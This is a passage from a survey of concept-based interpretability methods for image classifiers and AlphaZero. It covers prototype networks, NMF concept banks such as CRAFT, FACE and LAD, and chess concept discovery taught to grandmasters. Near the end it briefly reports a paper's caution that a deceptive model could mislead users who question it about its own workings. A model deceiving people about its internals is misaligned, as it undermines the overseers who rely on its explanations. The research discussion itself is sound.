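ProtoPShare starts with a trained ProtoPNet and merges similar prototypes from different classes. It compares how strongly two prototypes respond to every training image and merges those with the most similar responses. It doesn't use the distance between their vectors because the separation cost may have pushed prototypes for the same feature far apart. The merged prototype stays connected to all of the classes involved.

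In one case, 18 prototypes from 17 species became one, which the researchers describe as a belly brighter than the wings. If that description is right, the original training had separated the vectors without making the concepts different. In 195 of 285 answers, people judged the pair selected by the new measure to be more consistent than the pair with the closest vectors, and in 61 they judged it less consistent.

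*Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) went further with ProtoPool, in which classes share prototypes from the start. Each class has ten slots, and each slot begins with an almost equal chance of using any prototype in a common pool. Training concentrates each slot's probability on a single prototype, and a penalty makes it less likely that two slots in the same class end up with the same one.

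The paper reports these results for CUB birds, all with ResNet-34 as the base network. TesNet is a later network that has separate prototypes for each class, but they are trained to point in different directions.

| Network | Prototypes | Shared between classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 1,655 | No | 79.5% |
| ProtoPShare | 400 | Yes, after training | 74.7% |
| ProtoPool | 202 | Yes, from the start | 80.3% |
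| TesNet | 2,000 | No | 82.7% |

Merging prototypes after training gave accuracy almost 5 points lower than ProtoPNet's, while ProtoPool matched ProtoPNet with about an eighth of the prototypes. A model can therefore reach ProtoPNet's accuracy without reserving prototypes for individual classes, although TesNet was more accurate with ten times as many prototypes as ProtoPool.

Shared prototypes also make it possible to compare classes. On photographs of cars, ProtoPShare found four prototypes shared by the Audi S5 coupé and convertible, but none shared by the coupé and an Acura saloon. One ProtoPool prototype, which the researchers call a convex tailgate, serves nine car models, mostly luxury cars but also the Fiat 500.

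However, ProtoPool strengthens compactness. To favour narrow prototypes over vague background ones, it scores a prototype by its highest similarity minus its average similarity over the image, so a pattern that is present everywhere scores close to zero. In a study with 40 participants, this raised the average rating of the features' salience from 2.85 to 3.66 out of 5. It hardly affected accuracy, which was 85.5 per cent with the change and 85.3 without it (using a stronger base network).

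### Prototypes whose parts can move

Donnelly, Barnett and Chen (2021), in *Deformable ProtoPNet*, loosened the spatial restriction instead. Their prototypes consist of four or nine parts, each covering one grid position, and the network shifts the parts to fit each image. A prototype can therefore follow a bird's head and tail as the bird changes pose, and it can include some of the surroundings. The similarity score is the sum of the parts' similarities.

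On uncropped bird photographs with the base network ResNet-50, the four-part version reached 86.4 per cent accuracy whether its parts could move or were fixed in place, compared with 81.1 for a retrained ProtoPNet. Across seven base networks, letting the parts move changed the four-part version's accuracy by at most 0.4 points. It improved the nine-part version's accuracy by 4 to 6 points with two older base networks and made little difference with the other five. Most of the improvement over ProtoPNet must come from other changes, which included a different similarity measure and a stricter training objective.

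The main benefit of movement is thus a richer explanation, if readers can trust it. Donnelly and colleagues report that the network sometimes matched a prototype's part to a part of the image with a different meaning. All prototypes centred on the same position also have to move their parts in the same way. Each prototype still belongs to a single class, with the same kind of separation penalty as in ProtoPNet.

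## Class-by-class factorisation of image crops (2021 to 2023)

ACE puts each segment into a single cluster and discards most segments, so its explanation can't be turned back into a prediction and compared with the network's. Zhang and colleagues designed ICE to fix this by replacing clustering with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). CRAFT then applied NMF to crops of photographs. Like ACE, both methods analyse one class at a time.

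### Factorising every position

ICE runs whole photographs of one class through the network and records the activations of the last convolutional layer. Each position in a photograph's activation grid becomes one row of the matrix to be factorised, so 1,000 photographs with 7 by 7 grids give 49,000 rows. Zhang and colleagues expected most rows from a single class to represent recurring parts, such as a dog's eyes, mouth and ears, which the factorisation could separate.

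In many networks, the only operations after this layer are averaging over positions and one linear step, so a concept's weight for the class is the same in every image. The concept's contribution to the logit is that weight times its average amount across positions. ACE's clusters don't provide comparable amounts.

The researchers compared NMF with clustering and with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that allows negative numbers. PCA reproduced the network's outputs best, NMF came close, and clustering did worst. They also ran a study in which 157 people saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and picked the matching concept from five, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

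| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF's advantage over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. The clustering condition used the same grid positions as NMF, so the study compares two ways of grouping activations, not ICE with the whole of ACE. All five options came from the same class, so participants never had to decide whether, for example, a bus wheel and a van wheel were the same concept.

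### From crops to a concept bank

To explain the class "chain saw", CRAFT collects photographs that the network labels "chain saw", whether or not the label is right. Fel and colleagues wanted to understand the network rather than the people who labelled the data, and using only correctly classified photographs could hide the causes of mistakes.

CRAFT then crops rectangles from these photographs and enlarges them to the network's input size. Unlike ACE's segments, the crops need no grey filler, which can affect the activations. They also look more like the images modern networks are trained on, which are often cropped.

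The network processes each crop, and CRAFT averages a layer's activations over all positions. This gives one vector of p numbers per crop, and n crops give a matrix A with n rows and p columns. CRAFT then solves:

minimise ½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖², with no negative numbers in U or W

U contains the concept amounts, W contains the directions, and ‖A − UWᵀ‖² is the sum of the squared errors. Fel and colleagues used 25 directions per class. For "chain saw", the most relevant directions seemed to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. To explain a new photograph, CRAFT keeps W fixed and finds the non-negative amounts that best fit the photograph's activation.

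The solution may not be unique. The algorithm alternates between improving U and improving W until it reaches a local minimum, and another run may reach a different one. The researchers found little variation between runs in their tests of concept importance, but they acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed.

They also criticise ICE for finding concepts tied to a location, so that grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom count as two concepts. This doesn't follow from ICE's method, because all positions contribute rows to the same matrix, and reordering the rows doesn't change which directions fit best. ICE could still split grass in two if the network's own activations for grass differ between the top and bottom of an image, for example because the surroundings differ.

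### Splitting a concept and locating it

Late layers tend to merge the features of a class, because the network has to separate whole classes by the end. A late-layer concept may therefore mix features in a way that people can't interpret. CRAFT splits such a concept by taking the 10 per cent of crops with the highest amounts of it, computing their activations at an earlier layer, and factorising those activations into sub-concepts. This step introduces a form of human alignment, since CRAFT splits a concept when people find it hard to understand.

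CRAFT can also draw an attribution map for each concept. Standard methods for this require calculating how the concept's amount changes when a pixel changes, which is difficult here because the amounts come from solving an optimisation problem, not from a formula. Fel and colleagues use implicit differentiation, which uses the conditions that hold at the solution to calculate how the amounts respond to a small change in the activation. Ordinary backpropagation then carries the result back to the pixels.

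### Scoring concepts by random weakening

Fel and colleagues objected that TCAV's sensitivities are noisy, especially in layers far from the output. CRAFT instead multiplies each concept amount by its own random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation and records the logit Y. It repeats this many times and calculates a total Sobol index for each concept i:

Sᵢ = average variance of Y when only concept i's multiplier varies ÷ total variance of Y

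In the school bus example from the first section, wheel contributed 5 points to the "school bus" logit and yellow contributed 3. For a linear network like this one, a concept's index is its squared contribution divided by the sum of all the squared contributions. Wheel gets 25 ÷ 34 = 0.74 and yellow gets 9 ÷ 34 = 0.26, whereas TCAV gave both a score of 1.

But the index doesn't show whether an effect is positive or negative. For "moving van", the same photograph's wheel contributes +4 and its yellow contributes −3, so the indices are 0.64 and 0.36. Yellow counts against this class, but a reader who sees only the index could think it counts in favour.

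Fel and colleagues tested the Sobol ranking on 100,000 ImageNet photographs by adding or removing concepts in order of importance. The logit changed faster with this ranking than with TCAV's, which is good evidence that Sobol indices rank a given set of concepts better.

### Whether CRAFT helps people

Concept explanations should help people predict what a network will do. The researchers tested whether they do in three tasks: telling huskies from wolves with a biased classifier, classifying leaves, and telling kit foxes from red foxes. In each of three rounds, participants saw five training photographs with the network's prediction and an explanation, then predicted the network's output for seven new photographs without explanations. Between 22 and 32 people tried each concept method in each task.

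The utility score is the participants' average accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations. A score above 1 means the explanations helped.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without attribution maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best heatmap method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

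CRAFT helped most in the husky task, where accuracy in the last round was 95.5 per cent with CRAFT and 62.9 per cent without explanations. In the leaf task, its lead over the best heatmaps is too small to mean much with so few participants. In the fox task, people did worse with CRAFT than without explanations, and Fel and colleagues note that no method had yet beaten the baseline there.

The husky and fox tasks each involve only two classes, so the study shows that a pair of small banks can be useful but doesn't test whether people can follow a concept across many classes.

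A separate study with 73 volunteers tested the sub-concepts. Participants saw five crops from one class and looked for the one that came from a different concept. The 36 machine learning experts were right 70.2 per cent of the time for concepts and 74.8 per cent for sub-concepts. The 37 non-experts scored 61.1 and 67.0 per cent. Only the non-experts' improvement was statistically significant. All four scores are well above the 20 per cent expected from guessing, but low enough to show that many concepts weren't obvious.

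In another test, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which group it fit better. Both experts and non-experts chose the sub-concept about 75 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence, because a crop will usually resemble the narrower group more than the broader one, even if the network never uses the narrower group.

### Why crops make class banks work better

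In the first section, a factorisation of bus photographs alone merged wheel and yellow into one direction. To see when the two separate, suppose there are only three features, and photographs of four classes contain them in these amounts:

| Class | Wheel | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fire engine | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lemon | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The buses alone again need only one direction, (1, 1, 0), or "yellow wheel". The fire engines alone give "red wheel", (1, 0, 1). Neither bank contains "wheel", although both vehicles have wheels. Comparing the banks afterwards doesn't reveal the shared concept either, because the cosine similarity of the two directions is only 0.5.

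Now suppose we factorise all four classes together with three directions. Lemons contain only yellow, and negative amounts can't cancel out an unwanted feature, so one direction has to be pure yellow. Strawberries likewise require a pure red direction. The third direction has to provide the wheels of both vehicles. It can't contain red, because buses have none, or yellow, because fire engines have none. Wheel, yellow and red are therefore the only exact solution, apart from changes in order and scale.

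Whether pooling classes produces this result depends on the mix of classes and the size of the dictionary. Without the fruit, "yellow wheel" and "red wheel" would reproduce both vehicles. With four directions instead of three, the dictionary could store each class as a whole.

Crops can solve the problem within a single class. One crop of a bus might show only a wheel, (1, 0, 0), and another only yellow bodywork, (0, 1, 0). Two directions can reproduce these crops exactly only if one is wheel and the other is yellow. Cropping makes the features vary within the class, whereas they did not vary across whole photographs of buses. The compactness assumption therefore supports the class-specificity assumption, because a method that looks at small pieces can work with one class. ICE benefits similarly from treating positions separately, although each position also contains information from its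 surroundings.

Cropping can separate parts of an object, but not features that occupy the same pixels, such as the colour and shape of one part. Suppose the wheels are also yellow. Every crop that shows a wheel is then (1, 1, 0), while bodywork is still (0, 1, 0). "Wheel" and "yellow" reproduce these crops exactly, but so do "yellow wheel" and "yellow", and no crop of these buses can show which pair is right. Wheels of another colour would, and if no bus has them, they have to come from another class.

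### Concepts larger than a crop

The price of small crops is that large concepts don't fit. *FACE*, a 2025 successor to CRAFT, uses crops of 64 by 64 pixels. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a crop covers:

64² ÷ 224² = 4,096 ÷ 50,176 = 8.2 per cent

Such a crop can show a basketball or part of a jersey, but not the arrangement of players, court and crowd. If the network responds to that arrangement, the explanation has to leave it out or represent it using directions for smaller things.

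Larger crops would reduce this problem but make the other one worse, because they contain more features at once and so the features vary less independently. If each crop were the whole photograph, the bus bank would return to "yellow wheel".

The Visual Concept Connectome (VCC), which Kowal and colleagues published in 2024, uses the network's activations to set the size of the regions. It uses clustering instead of NMF and builds a graph for one class from 50 photographs. For each photograph, it divides the last layer's activations into regions, then subdivides each region using the layer before, and continues back through earlier layers. It enlarges the regions, runs them through the network with their surroundings blanked out, and clusters the results into concepts. It then uses a version of TCAV to estimate how much each concept contributes to concepts in later layers.

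In ResNet50, the average region covered 4 per cent of the photograph in the earliest of the four layers studied and 48 per cent in the last. ACE's segments covered about 2 per cent in every layer. The large regions are partly a result of the procedure, since dividing a photograph into two regions makes each cover 50 per cent on average. Still, the last layers typically had about two concepts per class, one for the object and one for the background. A method limited to crops of 8 per cent couldn't find concepts of that size.

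Kowal and colleagues also used the graphs to study a photograph of a tricycle that ResNet50 had classified as a rickshaw. They compared regions of the photograph with the concepts in both classes' graphs. The wheels and handlebars were closer to tricycle concepts, while the collapsible hood and the background were closer to rickshaw concepts, which may explain the error.

This is a practical way to compare two classes, but it assigns each region to whichever graph has the closest concept. If the network uses one wheel concept for both vehicles, the comparison won't show it. For the same reason, the researchers' suggestion that classes share many low-level concepts in early layers is plausible, but graphs built separately for each class can't confirm it.

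### The case for class banks

*FICNN* (2023), a framework for comparing ways of interpreting convolutional networks, lists two methods that use images of all classes, VEBI and PACE. Class-by-class analysis therefore wasn't the only option at the time, but researchers had practical reasons to prefer it.

A bank of 25 concepts is quick to read. It is within the 32-concept limit mentioned earlier, and many readers will look only at the top few. Someone who wants to know why a network confuses huskies with wolves doesn't need its concepts for unrelated classes such as teapots.

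Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, explain that most methods use a single class to avoid confounds between classes. A small class bank can also describe its class in more detail than an equally small shared dictionary. If 25 directions had to cover all of ImageNet, the factorisation would probably use them for broad differences, such as animals versus vehicles, whereas a class bank can use all 25 for one kind of object. For example, in one VCC for "jay", blue jays and other jays formed separate concepts.

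The third reason is computation. Sobol indices require additional runs for each concept, so scoring every direction in a shared dictionary of 49,152 would take roughly 2,000 times as many runs as scoring 25. A method could skip directions that are inactive in the class, so this argument is weaker for sparse dictionaries. Fitting a bank is also fast. Akash and colleagues measured 0.5 seconds per class for CRAFT's factorisation, or about eight minutes for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, excluding the time to compute the activations.

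Some class-based methods are slower. According to Kowal and colleagues, a VCC takes about 15 minutes for four layers and 36 hours for all layers. At that rate, 1,000 classes on one graphics card would take about 10 days for four layers and 4 years for all layers.

These arguments are strongest when a user cares about a few classes. A full set of CRAFT banks for ImageNet would contain 25,000 directions, with no indication of which ones represent the same concept. CRAFT found "human head" and "jeans" for the class "chain saw", and both could recur in hundreds of other banks.

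### Aligning the banks with predictions

Newer methods have continued to use class banks. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, argued that a small reconstruction error can still change the network's output a lot. They therefore added a second term to CRAFT's objective:

minimise ½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ × KL(original prediction, reconstructed prediction)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of class probabilities differ, and λ sets the strength of this term. Results on photographs of trains support including it. A ResNet-34 network had classified all the photographs correctly, but when the researchers replaced its activations with CRAFT's reconstructions, only 40 per cent of its predictions stayed the same, compared with all of them under FACE.

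FACE and CRAFT can also give different explanations. For a network that recognises grey hair, CRAFT's top concept was the hair, while FACE's was facial features. Bhusal and colleagues take FACE's result as a sign that the network relies on the face, and they warn against preferring an explanation because it looks sensible to people.

It is less clear that the new term is responsible for FACE's advantage. In a test on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the average divergence was 0.302 for every λ from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵, and higher for every larger λ tested. The researchers used 10⁻⁵ for ImageNet in another experiment. At that weight, the term doesn't seem to have reduced the divergence it penalises, so some of the improvement over CRAFT may come from other changes, such as a different starting point for the optimisation. However, the researchers report that a small λ improved their measures of faithfulness.

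The FACE paper lists class-specificity as a limitation of its method, though mainly because explanations of individual images would be useful. It also doesn't test whether people understand the method's concepts.

### Adding names to the banks

Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), by Akash and colleagues, adds human alignment to the class bank. For each class, a large language model generates 25 visual concepts, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. LAD then draws a small red circle on the image at each position of a grid and uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, to score the marked image against each concept name.

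These scores form a matrix S, which takes the place of the concept amounts. LAD keeps S fixed and learns only the directions:

A ≈ SWᵀ

Each direction therefore has a name from the start. For a new photograph, LAD keeps the directions fixed and estimates the amount of each from the network's activations.

The researchers compared the methods on 500 ImageNet classes with a ResNet-34 network. The insertion score is high if the prediction recovers quickly as the most important concepts are added, and the deletion score is high if the prediction fails quickly as they are removed.

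| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| LAD with learned amounts instead of CLIP scores | 0.942 | 0.507 |

The last row shows that the CLIP scores make a large difference to the deletion results. Akash and colleagues conclude that language helps the method find directions that matter to the classifier. But CLIP's scores were fairly uniform before the fitting, so each direction may instead capture a broad mixture of the class's features. Removing such a direction would also damage the prediction quickly, whatever its name. The evidence that directions match their names is mainly example images, such as "maple neck" marking the necks of several electric guitars.

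Increasing the number of concepts per class from 10 to 100 raised the deletion score from 0.860 to 0.956. The researchers kept 25 for their main experiments to match earlier methods and to keep the lists easier to read.

LAD worked less well in two other settings. On photographs of skin lesions, its deletion score was 0.418, compared with 0.954 on photographs of retinas. Most of the concepts marked the edge of the lesion and the surrounding skin, not the interior, which matters most for diagnosis. On a vision transformer, the deletion score was 0.02, which is hard to interpret because the transformer classifies images using a separate token that the test left unchanged. But the maps were also diffuse, and the one for "large ears" covered an elephant's entire head.

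### When one photograph has several labels

Class banks are harder to interpret when photographs contain several labelled objects. Amjad, Seitz and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Confusion Trends in Concept-based XAI for Multi-Label Classification*, trained two kinds of network on the 20 most common labels in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They explained the networks with CRAFT and CRP, a method that traces a prediction back through individual channels. People appeared prominently in one network's explanations for "tennis racket", probably because photographs of rackets usually show someone holding one.

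The researchers measured the distinctiveness of two concepts as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their directions. They also estimated a concept error by checking which concepts belonged to the labelled object. The table shows CRAFT's results for "person" on a good and a poor version of each network.

| Network | Concept error | Distinctiveness | Confusion with other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, good | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
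| ResNet50, poor | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| VGG-16, good | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| VGG-16, poor | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

Amjad and colleagues conclude that distinct concepts reduce confusion. The numbers fit this, but they cover only four networks, and the two poor ones are worse on every measure. Poor training could cause both the overlapping concepts and the confusion.

The measures also treat class-specificity as a standard that networks should meet. They take low distinctiveness as a sign of possible learning errors, although two labels may have similar directions because the network uses one concept for both. The concept error counts anything outside the labelled object as wrong. But if the network uses people as evidence for tennis rackets, "person" is a correct part of the explanation, even if it is a poor reason for the prediction.

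## Looking for concepts that people do not have (2021 to 2025)

An image classifier learns from photographs that people took and classes that people chose, so we would expect at least some of its concepts to match human ones. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied a network without this influence. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A search procedure uses these numbers to explore possible continuations before AlphaZero moves.

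### Probing for known chess concepts

McGrath and colleagues took most of their concepts from existing chess programs, which contain formulas for many ideas from human chess theory. The concepts included passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop), mobility and the evaluation of a whole position. For each concept, they fitted a linear formula that predicts its value from the activations, and repeated this for many layers and stages of training.

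They could predict many concepts more accurately from the activations than from the raw description of the board, so the network had computed something relevant to those concepts. They also used the human concepts to predict AlphaZero's estimate of the game's result. Early in training, the estimate depended mainly on material, the total value of each side's pieces. King safety and mobility became important predictors only later.

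This is good evidence that a network can develop human-like concepts without human examples. But the predictions were usually incomplete, and this kind of probing can't explain the rest. AlphaZero might use concepts that aren't on the list, or its version of king safety might differ from the formula. The researchers also note that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

The journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), also applied non-negative matrix factorisation to the activations to look for concepts beyond those it had probed for. It reports several factors that people could interpret. These support the probing results but don't show what the other factors represent.

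A failed probe is equally hard to interpret. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They detected six human concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in early layers, but typically with only 50 to 65 per cent by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that the later layers drift towards "alien representations", but low scores for six known concepts don't show that unknown ones have replaced them. Layers close to the output may instead mostly encode which move to play, and no longer keep the reasons for it in a form that a simple probe can read.

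### Finding a concept from two lines of play

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched directly for new concepts. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that can help another person or system solve a task, and they represent it as a direction in AlphaZero's activation space. They focused on concepts that motivate a plan over several moves.

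Their method compares the line of play that AlphaZero's search rates best with a weaker line from the same search. At each step t, the network has an activation z⁺ₜ in the best line and z⁻ₜ in the weaker one. The method looks for a direction v that satisfies:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Among the directions that satisfy this, it chooses the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to set most entries to zero. The researchers reverse the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. They ignore pairs of lines with about the same search rating, since the choice between them may be arbitrary.

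A direction consisting only of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so a working version needs some minimum gap between the two sides. Suppose a layer has just two numbers per position, and the activations at two steps are:

| Step | Best line | Weaker line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 2) | (2, 3) |

With a minimum gap of 1, the smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0). It gives 1.5 against 0.5 at the first step and 2 against 1 at the second. The concept depends only on the first number, which is higher in the best line at both steps.

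The real layers are far larger. One of the two that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 numbers per position, so a few inequalities leave many possible directions. To narrow the choice, they added weaker lines that branch off later in the plan. A direction found from one position could still easily be a coincidence, and most of the method is filtering the candidates.

### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

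The researchers started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move. This favours knowledge that AlphaZero acquired late in training. For each candidate direction, they then collected other positions, which they call prototypes, where the direction also separated the best line from a weaker one.

The first filter tests whether a concept can be taught to another network. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that agrees with the final version's preferred move in fewer than 20 per cent of the test positions. It trains on some of the prototypes by imitating the final version's move probabilities, and the researchers test it on the rest. A comparison student trains on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

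Students that trained on prototypes improved more than the comparison students. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they played new ones as well as versions of AlphaZero that had trained by self-play for 10,000 to 250,000 iterations. However, they also improved more on random positions, so some of the benefit must be general, perhaps because the prototypes are unusually instructive positions. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

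The second filter compares each concept with human games. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network and extracted the main directions of variation in each set. They then calculated:

novelty = error when rebuilding v from k human-game directions − error when rebuilding v from k AlphaZero-game directions

A concept passed if this was positive for every k tested. The filter removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates survived both stages.

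A separate measurement supports the idea that AlphaZero's games contain patterns missing from human games. In the layer with 16,384 numbers, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the same number of positions from human games. The raw board descriptions spanned 728 directions for AlphaZero's games and 730 for human games, so AlphaZero's positions weren't more varied to begin with. But a pattern can be missing from human games because few people play the openings that lead to it. "New" here means absent from a sample of human games, which is a much weaker claim than being beyond human understanding.

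### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations but no name or description of the concepts, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Each phase had about four puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

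| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose the natural developing move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop from g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is normally a bad trade. White is better here because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and would be losing if that pawn had not moved.

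Another puzzle for the same concept leads to a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king, which the grandmaster called "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of this concept's four puzzles at first and two of four after studying it. Schut and colleagues say it isn't immediately clear what the examples have in common. They linked the concept's direction to known concepts, including control of space and recapturing pieces, but could give only a rough description, so the grandmaster may have learned something that nobody in the study could define.

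### What a study of four experts can establish

A few people are enough to show that something is possible. The four players, who are among the world's best, missed three quarters of the puzzles at first, so the moves weren't obvious to them. All four improved, which would happen one time in 16 if each were equally likely to do better or worse.

Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, which Schut and colleagues report as statistically significant with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the published counts imply at least 0.3 if the 13 concepts are the sample. The gain could still be significant, but the evidence is weaker than reported, especially since concepts taught to the same player aren't fully independent.

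The larger problem is that the grandmasters, unlike the student networks, had no comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions. The players may have learned to look for strange moves in general, or the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues discuss both possibilities and argue that top players are harder to influence in this way because they already look for non-obvious ideas, but they describe the study as only a proof of concept.

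The study also can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers had already removed those that another network couldn't learn from examples. They also considered only concepts that correspond to a single direction with few non-zero entries, and acknowledge that others may exist.

### Concepts that cannot be translated

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider what would follow if people could never understand some concepts. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network through its internal computations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi divide a model's concepts into those that people already have and those they don't. People could learn some of the concepts they lack, with effort and good explanations. The rest, which the paper calls alien concepts, causally affect the model's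 computation but have no effective translation into human terms.

The goal of interpretability is to help people understand how a model works. If the model relies heavily on alien concepts, any explanation that people can understand must leave out something important. Interpretability therefore depends on people being able to understand most of a model's important concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time and aids such as external memory. Its weak form is only that they can understand most of the important behaviour.

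They compare this with computation, where any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. Perhaps any sufficiently capable intelligence can likewise understand any other of its class. But they don't define the class, and they say they offer no arguments for the principle. It would also be hard to refute by experiment, because if people fail to learn a concept, the explanation may have been poor. If they succeed, as the grandmasters may have done, that shows only that this concept wasn't alien.

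The argument identifies a real limit, but researchers could still locate an alien concept, measure its contribution to a logit and remove it without understanding it. They could do useful safety work this way, although it would be hard to predict how the concept would behave in new situations.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also doubt that any method can describe a model entirely in its own terms. Even methods without labels depend on human theories about what concepts are like. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are built on the assumptions that concepts are directions and that few are active at once. A concept that doesn't fit these assumptions may look untranslatable only because the method represents it badly.

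### A model that teaches

The grandmasters could study AlphaZero's moves but couldn't ask it questions. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes using language models' ability to hold a conversation. Its lead author, Been Kim, also led the work on TCAV and contributed to both AlphaZero studies.

In agentic interpretability, the model keeps track of what the user knows and actively helps the user understand the model over several turns. A language model with AlphaZero's skill might infer that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional plans, then set puzzles just beyond the player's ability. The player could ask why another move fails. These examples are hypothetical, and the paper does not test them.

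The proposed test checks whether the learner can predict the value of a machine concept for new examples after the conversation. For "chess concept 23", the learner guesses whether the concept applies to new positions, and the researchers compare the guesses with a function f that returns the correct value for any position. The learner doesn't need to recognise the concept beforehand or be able to name it. If f isn't available, researchers can measure success at a task instead, such as whether the player's rating improves.

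This is a more direct test than the one the grandmasters took. They had to find AlphaZero's move, which also requires calculation, and never had to judge whether a particular concept applied. But a learner could still score well by using a cue that usually accompanies the concept, just as a bottleneck model can predict "black wings" by recognising the species. The new examples should therefore include cases where the concept and its usual cues do not occur together.

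The approach also depends on a cooperative model that can explain itself. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues note that models often can't accurately explain why they behave as they do, and that a deceptive model could mislead the user. They recommend inspecting the network's internals for high-stakes safety work, and suggest combining this with conversation by questioning a model while altering its activations. Conversations vary with the person taking part, which makes experiments hard to repeat. The researchers suggest using language models as stand-ins for human learners during development, but the final test still requires people.

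### Rediscovering known anatomy

In biology, a concept that nobody has described could be a scientific finding. But no labels exist for checking an unknown trait, so *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a sparse autoencoder could find known traits without being given labels for them. The autoencoder extracted concepts from DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without class labels.

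For fish, they trained the autoencoder on 56,300 images and tested it on 4,600 others in which biologists had labeled ten body parts. Seven of the ten parts matched a concept reasonably well (average precision of at least 0.3). Parts that covered more of the images had better matches. Unknown traits may well be small or rare, so the method could be worse at discovering them.

The butterfly test is closer to how a biologist might use the method. *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* have evolved subspecies that look almost identical. Beattie and colleagues ranked concepts by how well their highest activation in each image separated the two members of a pair:

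selectivity = 2 × |P − 0.5|

Here P is the chance that a random butterfly from one group has a higher activation than a random butterfly from the other. A selectivity of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. A butterfly expert on the team examined the top five concepts for each of three pairs. In every pair, the top concept matched a trait that biologists already use to tell the two apart, such as the fringe of the hindwing. Three to five of the five concepts in each pair matched such traits. One image strongly activated a concept for a species other than the one on its label, and the label turned out to be wrong.

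Beattie and colleagues fairly state that they have validated an instrument and have not yet made new biological discoveries. Their results make it more plausible that an unfamiliar concept near the top of the ranking is worth investigating. But the results can't show whether the concepts that matched no known trait were new traits or noise, because the test counts only matches with existing knowledge. It would have helped if the expert had also judged some lower-ranked concepts without knowing their rank.

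### Tests that do not require recognition

A biologist could check an unfamiliar trait by measuring it on new specimens. If it still separated the subspecies, it would be real whether or not DINOv3 used it. An explanation of the network needs evidence that the trait is part of the network's computation, because a trait can be real and teachable even if the network doesn't use it.

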